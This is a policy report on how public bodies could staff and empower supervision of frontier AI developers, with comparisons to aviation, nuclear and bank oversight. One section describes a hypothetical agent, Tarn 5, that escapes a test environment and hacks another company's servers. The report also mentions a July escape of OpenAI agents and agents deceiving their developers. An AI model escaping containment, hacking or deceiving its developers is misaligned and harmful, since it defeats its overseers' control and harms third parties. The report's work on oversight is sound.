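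| Pace of major releases at each developer | Person-weeks a year | Specialists | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months, full check each time | 960 | 24 | 34 |
| Every four weeks, full check for four releases and a six-week check for the other nine | 1,284 | 32 | 46 |
| Every four weeks, full check each time | 2,580 | 65 | 93 |
| Every two weeks, full check each time | 4,920 | 123 | 176 |

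The AI Office's safety unit has about 38 people, but it may be too small even for the slowest pace, because not all of them are testers and the Office also has to read the replies to its requests for information. At one release every four weeks, the total number of specialists needed is close to the 100 people that the Code's drafters wanted for the unit. That match is partly luck, because the figure of 30 person-weeks per check is a guess. If each check took 60, even the slowest pace would require 42 specialists.

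A supervisor needs fewer specialists if it gives minor updates a lighter check, as in the second row. But it first needs specialists to decide which updates are minor. Developers will want as many releases as possible to count as minor, and a small change in training or in the tools a model can use may make the model much more dangerous.

Relying on licensed verifiers would reduce the number of specialists the supervisor needs by more. Suppose each developer releases a model every four weeks, and the supervisor repeats the tests for one release in four and spends six person-weeks reading the verifier's files for each of the others. The supervisor would then need about 29 specialists instead of 65. But the verifiers would still need testers, who would come from the same small field.

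Averages also understate the staff needed in the busiest months. If all six developers released a model in the same month, full tests would require 36 people at once, 12 of them specialists in biological or chemical weapons. A supervisor with 24 specialists would have to delay some tests or do them badly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators will have more companies to cover if the industry becomes less concentrated. If there were 12 developers instead of six, with the same number of incidents per developer, every figure in the table would double.

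### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had strong legal powers over Boeing and too few engineers to check its work. Boeing couldn't sell the 737 MAX to airlines until the FAA certified it. But the law let the FAA delegate much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, who examined designs and approved them on the agency's behalf.

In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA lacked an effective way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee certification work delegated to companies. According to the inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty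 reading from a single sensor.

In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control function, to assess it independently. It also heard of undue pressure on some of the Boeing employees doing this certification work.

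More engineers might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a larger office could have been deceived too. But an FAA specialist who had followed the software closely would have had a better chance of noticing that Boeing made it much more powerful during development.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it can penalise a manufacturer whose managers interfere with their work. Manufacturers have to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to review certain critical features before it can delegate their approval. The Act also authorised money to recruit engineers and other technical experts.

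The problem persisted after the reforms. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. That June, FAA administrator Mike Whitaker told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. It had since sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories.

AI verifiers would work for companies separate from the developers, unlike the Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft. But a licensing body with too few specialists would still struggle, as the FAA did, to decide what to examine itself, because it would learn about each model mainly from the organisations it supervised.

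### Pay

*Regulating AI Agents* compares base pay for senior technical staff, drawing on official pay scales, job advertisements and salary websites.

| Employer | Base pay for technical staff, US dollars |
|---|---|
| AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| AISI | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| CAISI | Under about 200,000, the usual federal ceiling |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Frontier developers' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000 |

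The developers' pay figures exclude shares, and some of their jobs in Europe pay more than $724,000 without them. The AI Office's figures come from 2024 pay scales. In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000.

EU officials pay little tax, which narrows the pay gap. But an engineer at the bottom of the developers' range who lost 40 percent of her salary to tax would still keep about $145,000, a third more than the top of the AI Office's 2024 range before deductions.

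The AI Office pays policy and legal staff on the same $52,000 to $109,000 scale as engineers, while AISI offers policy staff only $49,000 to $74,000. The AI Office therefore pays policy officers fairly well but engineers poorly. The Commission could fix much of this problem by varying pay according to the skills it needs, without raising everyone's salary.

The AI Office has hired people from Google and AISI, even though both pay more. A government job can offer early access to several companies' models and a chance to influence policy. These benefits appeal most to people who already care about the risks and can afford the pay cut, and there may not be enough of them to fill a hundred posts.

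### Hiring rules, clearances and short contracts

The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many in it prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. AISI, by contrast, can consider people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs.

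Recruitment in Brussels also takes several months, and some candidates accept other offers while they wait. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

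CAISI needs testers with security clearances for some of its most valuable tests, which use classified information about weapons. Clearances generally require American citizenship and can take many months, which rules out or delays many of the field's researchers.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts at the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, Politis expects about 40, shared between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, and reports that the Commission has been advertising contract positions for both. Contract staff in the Commission's departments can generally stay for no more than six years, so the Office may lose people just as they become most useful.

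Other public bodies want the same people. Germany's draft law would give its national AI authority 100 posts, and the Commission has asked for 2,500 more computing specialists across the EU's institutions in its budget proposal for 2028 to 2034, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025. Their move did little harm to public oversight as a whole, but it took staff from the AI Office, which is the one of the two bodies with legal powers.

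Turnover makes every staffing estimate too low. If specialists stay for two years on average and each replacement takes six months to hire and clear, a post is empty for a fifth of the time. The supervisor in the slowest case above would need 30 posts to keep 24 people at work, and new hires would still need time to learn the job.

### Special pay scales and tours of duty

Higher pay is probably the cheapest remedy. Paying 40 specialists an extra $100,000 each would cost $4 million a year, and one mistaken decision about a frontier model could easily cost more. The obstacle is mostly political, because a young engineer might then earn more than the director-general. AISI got around this because the government freed it from much of the usual civil-service bureaucracy.

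The CAISI bill that a House committee approved in June would allow special pay for 15 experts, fewer than two-thirds of the specialists needed in the slowest case. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding retention bonuses and special hiring authorities, which let an agency skip some of the normal competition for federal jobs.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Someone on leave from a developer would know current methods better than most permanent staff. The supervisor would have to keep them away from their employer's models, which seems manageable with six developers, because they could still work on the other five. But they would see rivals' secrets and then return to their employer. Recruits from universities and nonprofits would pose less of this risk, though they might also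 hope for a job at a developer afterwards.

Short secondments work better for testing than for enforcement. An uplift study may take only a few months, while a case against a large company can outlast two or three secondments. A supervisor therefore needs a core of permanent staff who remember what the company promised earlier.

### Fees on developers

Developers could easily afford to pay for their own supervision. Even if administrators cost as much as engineers, the 93 staff in the monthly case would cost about $33 million a year at $350,000 each, or $5.4 million for each of six companies.

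The EU charges the largest online platforms a supervision fee under the Digital Services Act of up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. The AI Act doesn't appear to create a similar fee for models. Copying the formula would be a mistake, because net income means profit, and an AI developer can have high revenue and still make a loss. A fee based on revenue or on the number of major releases would be more reliable. Charging by release would also bring in more money when the workload rises.

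Fees can't speed up security clearances or increase the number of biosecurity specialists. They would also do little to help the AI Office hire engineers unless the Commission could use the money to pay them above its normal scale.

### Contracts with outside evaluators

The AI Office has bought some of the expertise it lacks. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of its six lots cover particular risks, such as hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. Contractors help the Office set risk thresholds, build tests that only the Commission can use, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on demand, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence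 Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*.

The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was worth only €1.8 million, according to the forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. That would pay for about two full-time specialists over the three-year contract at the Institute for Progress's rate. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists six organisations that will share the work.

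The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, could know what is in the Commission's private tests while it works for companies that must pass them. SaferAI, another member, helped organise a public letter in July urging the Commission to use its new powers with confidence. A developer challenging a fine could argue that a campaigner for enforcement had helped write the thresholds, although SaferAI's conflict isn't financial and the letter's advice may well be right.

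The Office could reduce these problems by having its own staff write some of the test questions and by barring contractors' employees from working on the same risk for a developer at the same time. Banning contractors from having developers as clients at all would separate the two more fully, but the Office might then receive no good bids. SecureBio won a contract from CAISI before it won the European one, so two governments now depend partly on the same small group for biological tests, and both could miss a danger that the group overlooks.

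Outside expertise on hacking may be easier to buy. Britain's AISI received 18 bids for a contract on cyber and autonomous capabilities that it awarded in July 2025, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. AISI has also bought tests in bulk, through a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations over about five months (Contracts Finder, 2025). AISI's own researchers can judge the quality of this work, but a body without such researchers would have to take the contractor's word for it.

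### AI tools for supervisors

Supervisors can also use AI for some of the work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* suggests that automated evaluations could limit regulators' costs if they were good enough. If AI tools halved the time for each full check, the monthly case would require about 35 specialists instead of 65. Ball doubts that governments will adopt such tools as quickly as private firms.

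The saving is plausible for reading documents and running standard tests. A supervisor should probably use a model from a developer other than the one it is examining, and have people recheck a random sample of the results, given METR's doubts about the OpenAI model that read its transcripts.

Supervisors that use AI tools can spend less on salaries but must spend more on computing. AISI found in March 2026 that models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when testers gave them larger computing budgets, so a supervisor that economises on computing may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. *Regulating AI Agents* says it is unclear how the AI Office plans to obtain computing power, although the sixth lot of the Office's tender may cover part of the need.

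## The statutory powers credible oversight would need

A supervisor needs legal powers as well as enough specialists. Britain's AISI has plenty of testers but can't compel developers to provide a model. The EU AI Office has that power but few people to do the testing. The European, American and British cases point to ten powers that a public authority might want over developers and their evaluators.

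### What each power is for

- Demanding records lets a supervisor compare a developer's public claims with what its staff wrote at the time.
- Entering premises lets inspectors see systems and question staff before the company has decided what to show them. On its first two visits to OpenAI, METR had only transcripts that OpenAI had selected.
- Testing models before release, and while the company uses them internally, can reveal a danger early enough to act on it. Developers may never release some of their strongest models, so a power to test only products would miss them.
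- Licensing evaluators lets a supervisor keep careless ones out of the market, and inspecting their working papers shows which ones are careless.
- Appointing evaluators, or paying them from a common fund, stops a developer from rewarding a lenient one with more work.
- Seeing unredacted reports lets a supervisor check whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassment.
- Protecting evaluators and whistleblowers from lawsuits and retaliation brings in information that the supervisor wouldn't have known to ask for.
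- Ordering a pause or a correction can prevent harm while the facts are still unclear.
- Fining a developer gives it a reason to obey the other orders.
- Raising fees pays for specialists without a yearly political decision.

### Who has these powers now

In the table, "partial" means a power covers only some models, companies or documents, or belongs to a private verifier. The state column leaves out general laws, such as the consumer law California is using against OpenAI. Britain has no frontier AI law, so its column shows the general position.

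| Power | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand records | Present | Partial: set reports | Partial: set reports and audit files | Absent |
| Enter premises | Absent | Absent | Partial: verifier only | Absent |
| Test before release and in internal use | Partial: unclear before release | Absent | Partial: through the verifier | Absent: needs consent |
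| License and inspect evaluators | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Appoint or pay evaluators | Partial: for the Commission's own tests | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| See unredacted reports | Present: by request to the developer | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Protect evaluators and whistleblowers | Present | Partial: developers' staff in California and Illinois | Present | Partial: general employment law |
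| Order a pause or correction | Partial: unclear before release | Absent | Partial: through a court | Absent |
| Fine developers | Present | Present: through a court | Present | Absent |
| Raise fees from developers | Absent | Partial: New York and Illinois | Present | Absent |

The EU has the strongest powers over developers, and only the American draft would license evaluators. None of these laws lets a government inspector enter a frontier developer's offices.

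Whistleblower protections are fairly good as written. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees, so it should protect an outside tester who reports a breach of the AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a section of the American draft that bars developers from retaliating against whistleblowers. The draft also shields licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. The court orders in the table come from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which mentions injunctions as well as civil penalties for developers that don't comply.

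The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's provisions on frontier safety, would change three rows of the table. It adds a major power by letting the commerce secretary order a pause. It has no whistleblower section. Its fees on developers need only cover the cost of keeping a register of developers, so the fees wouldn't pay for the specialists who license verifiers.

Britain could enact the powers it lacks through a single bill, which the government has not yet introduced. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argued that a well-designed British law could also influence how foreign developers behave.

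### How reactor inspectors and bank examiners get in

A company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor, and 10 C.F.R. § 50.70 requires licence holders to open their records, premises and activities to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operator must give resident inspectors a private, rent-free office. Once these inspectors have passed the identity, security and safety checks, the operator must let them in as quickly and freely as its regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

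Bank examiners rely on 12 U.S.C. § 481. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, appoints the examiners and decides how often they examine each bank. They can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, some examiners work on site all year.

In both industries, access is a condition of doing business. No American AI developer needs a licence to train a model, so Congress would have to create such a condition. A possible starting point is the FRONTIER Act, which would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement. But the statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is only $10,000 a day. The bill doesn't attach any right of inspection to the filing requirement.

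Stationing inspectors in a developer's offices is also less important than it looks. Michael Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, calls the image of resident nuclear inspectors powerful but somewhat misleading. He thinks the essential features are broad rights to information, continuous monitoring and staff who get to know one company well. He finds finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power. This seems right, because a reactor's design stays much the same for decades, while a developer's systems, like a bank's loans and investments, can change within weeks.

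### What Wills, Werbach and Conti-Brown take from bank supervision

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff without first opening an investigation. They can then choose to give informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or take formal enforcement action. A company that cooperates can expect lighter treatment.

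Wills recommends supervision only for industries that meet three conditions, which he sets out in the longer article that he summarises, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025): no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He argues that frontier AI qualifies, because detailed rules would soon be out of date and many of the worst risks are still speculative.

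His legal mechanism would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and help spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also learn about new abilities the company had not announced and how it used its own models.

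The third condition is the hardest to meet. A supervisor with too few specialists could gather a lot of information without understanding it. Wills accepts that the agency would have to compete with industry for staff, and hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract some specialists.

Charnock and colleagues cite *Supervising Risk* (2026), by Wharton professors Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, as arguing that AI oversight could learn from industries with on-site reviews. A hostile blog post, A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), quotes a May op-ed by two unnamed Wharton professors, apparently the same pair. The op-ed calls bank supervision the best model for overseeing the most advanced AI companies. It argues that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone, too important to leave to market discipline and too changeable for one-time approval. Banks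 also show supervisors information they could never safely publish.

The op-ed proposes an AI supervisor funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have protection from day-to-day political pressure. The proposal fits Conti-Brown's earlier work on banks. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe supervision as a way for government and banks to manage financial risk together, and see a lasting tension between fixed rules and officials' discretion.

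The record of bank supervision is mixed. Michael Barr's *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025) cites research showing that banks under closer oversight are safer than their peers and just as profitable. Barr is a governor of the Federal Reserve and used to lead its supervision, so he has a stake in that conclusion. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) starts from the spring 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in American history.

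Examiners saw many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did not make the bank fix them in time. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. This complicates the account in A Plebe's Site, which blames regulators who were too incompetent, lazy or complacent to notice the danger. An AI supervisor could also find problems and fail to get them fixed, even with staff in every developer's office, so its findings should come with deadlines and a named official who has to act when a deadline passes.

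### The first 72 hours after an escape

Suppose that Tarn, a fictional developer, already sells its Tarn 4 model in Europe and Britain. In March 2027, with all three state laws in force, an agent running on its unreleased Tarn 5 escapes a test environment in California and breaks into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and Tarn's staff notice the escape within hours.

| Authority | What it could demand | What it could inspect | What it could stop |
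|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | An incident report and answers to an RFI, probably after the 72 hours | Tarn 4, if the legal conditions are met; no premises | Sales of Tarn 4 in an emergency; probably not the internal test |
| California | Possibly no incident report; documents by subpoena | Nothing under SB 53 | The test, if a judge agrees |
| New York and Illinois | A report within 72 hours, but probably not for this incident | Nothing | Nothing without a court |
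| US Commerce Department today | Nothing under an AI law | Whatever Tarn agrees to show CAISI | Foreign nationals' access, by export controls |
| UK AISI | Nothing | Whatever Tarn agrees to show | Nothing |

The AI Office might hear about an incident first. OpenAI told it about the July escape, though the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that the Act requires such reports only "if we're lucky". The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Requests for information are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic took at least 18 days to answer the Office's questions this autumn.

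Because nobody was hurt, Tarn would probably not have to report the escape to New York or Illinois unless the agent had also deceived the company in a seriously dangerous way. Officials might learn of it from the victim or the news instead. California's attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order under general law, but would need evidence, most of which would be on Tarn's computers.

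The Commerce Department could act fastest, because it can impose export controls by letter, as it did on Anthropic in June. But those controls covered foreign nationals, so similar controls on Tarn would let its American staff keep running Tarn 5 and continue the dangerous test. Criminal investigators could seek a search warrant over the break-in, but then the first officials to enter Tarn's offices might know about hacking and not about frontier models.

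If the Great American draft were law, CAISI could request Tarn's unredacted audit files and order another audit, and the government could ask a court for an injunction. A new audit would be unlikely to finish in three days, but the existing files might at least show how Tarn had planned to contain its agents.

The FRONTIER Act would help more. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. The government could order a special assessment immediately afterwards. If Tarn's verifier decided the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

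The secretary could then suspend Tarn's development and internal use of the model, and the order would by default cover modified copies and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violating the order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. However, the secretary could act only if the risk exceeded the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company might not qualify unless it showed that the agent could cause much greater harm.

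A resident inspector would have an advantage under any of these laws because she would already know how Tarn isolates its agents and whom to ask for the logs. She could check within hours whether other agents were still running. After the July attack, OpenAI and METR took until 29 July to agree on what METR would investigate, three weeks after OpenAI had launched the agents.

### Mistaken and political orders

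The value of a power to pause models depends on the judgement of the official who uses it. A mistaken order could keep a useful model from cyber defenders, and a political one could punish a company for its opinions. Political misuse is a real risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that in March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, so the courts have not agreed on how far the government can go.

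The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed safeguards of any of these proposals. The secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can't reissue it unless the facts are materially different. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must share the evidence and show that it supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days.

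These rules are good but have some large gaps. The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, and no court can review a provisional order before it becomes final unless the developer raises a constitutional claim, so a wrong order could stand for six weeks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes emergency orders with prompt judicial review, which would be better.

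The bill requires a technical assessment for a final order only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, so a secretary who publishes none can skip it. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. In June CAISI's specialists had little influence on the decision about Anthropic's models, and this bill could allow that to happen again.

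The proposal would make it harder to repeat what happened with Anthropic. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to set aside a restriction imposed for that reason in any other way. But an official could still avoid the procedure by using export controls and giving a different reason, and the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the concern.

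### Capture and leaks

Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see its risks as the company does, and may hope for a job there. Wills considers this danger particularly serious where industry pays much better. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, suggested in an article in the newspaper Al Bayan that lead examiners should move between AI companies every three years. The Comptroller of the Currency lets them stay at a bank for five. An agency supervising AI companies would lose a lot of knowledge through rotation, since it may have only two or three people who understand a given developer's systems. It would lose less if it moved the lead examiner but kept some of the team in place.

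Hughes also wants supervisors to run stress tests in which a company must show that its staff can override or shut down a model in a scenario they have not seen before. A friendly examiner would find it harder to soften the result of such a test than a written rating, because the result is whether the staff regained control.

A supervisor that holds several developers' secrets is also a target for spies. A Plebe's Site objects that the federal government is bad at keeping out Chinese hackers and that its employees leak. Wills accepts the risk and calls for strong protection against leaks and attacks. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident reports to officials who specifically need them, and exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests.

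On-site inspection can reduce the risk, as it does with embedded evaluators. Under banking law, a bank that gives its supervisor a legally privileged document can still withhold it from people who sue the bank. A similar rule for AI would give developers' lawyers less reason to keep frank safety assessments from the government.

### Limits in the US Constitution

Under the Fourth Amendment, officials usually need a warrant to inspect a business without its consent. The Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). It has made exceptions for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. A law that allowed warrantless inspections of frontier AI developers by treating them as a fifth such industry would invite a legal challenge.

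Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by providing for administrative warrants. A judge can issue one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a crime. Congress could also make consent to inspections a condition of a licence, as it is for reactors. Under *Patel*, a business must generally be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it can be penalised for refusing a demand for records. An ordinary subpoena allows this, but it takes time that a supervisor may not have after a model escapes.

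The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Courts usually let it require plain facts about a product, but they are more suspicious of required opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. A developer could argue that a compulsory report on its model's catastrophic risk similarly demands an opinion. Requests for test results, logs and incident dates would be less vulnerable to this challenge. The state laws that let each developer describe its own approach to risk are also less vulnerable, but they let a developer set itself an easy standard.

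Congress also can't give government power to a private body that no official controls. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the Commission power to change them, and another appeals court upheld the amended law. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the agency made the final decisions.

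Licensed AI verifiers would probably survive such a challenge, since they would only report and recommend, while officials approved their methods and decided on penalties. A verifier that could block a release by itself would be more vulnerable. Kalkar and colleagues' rule that findings should be evidence and not verdicts therefore makes legal as well as practical sense.

### Agreed and disputed powers

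Most of the detailed proposals would have developers report incidents and let outsiders check their safety work, and would have somebody check those outsiders. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also let some regulators see unredacted reports, and would protect auditors from legal action only if they follow established good practice. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar through a government department. The legislative proposals all include fines, but of different sizes.

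People disagree more about who should do the main checking. Brundage and colleagues and the FRONTIER Act give most of it to private bodies. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government do it with help from accredited verifiers, and eventually have the government assign one verifier to each type of risk. Assigning verifiers would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one, but this approach would need a much larger public staff.

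Proposals also differ on whether government inspectors should have a right to enter developers' premises. Wills, Hughes and the Wharton professors want something like this, while the American bills give access to private verifiers instead. A right of entry would not require many inspectors, because they could use it only after an incident or when a developer's documents were inconsistent. It would also make the power to demand records more useful, since a developer would know that inspectors might check on site whether it had handed over everything.

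People disagree most about whether developers should need permission to train or release a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual path towards requiring it. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and later submit risk assessments, and they might eventually need approval for each run and release. Regulators could also inspect data centres for secret training and deny advanced chips to companies that refused oversight. The FRONTIER Act requires only registration and otherwise lets developers proceed unless the government stops them.

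The power to approve training runs in advance would give the public the most protection if regulators used it well. It would also do the most harm if mishandled, because delays at an understaffed agency would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. Regulators would have to judge a training run before anyone could test the finished model, and nobody can yet predict reliably which dangerous abilities a model will have.
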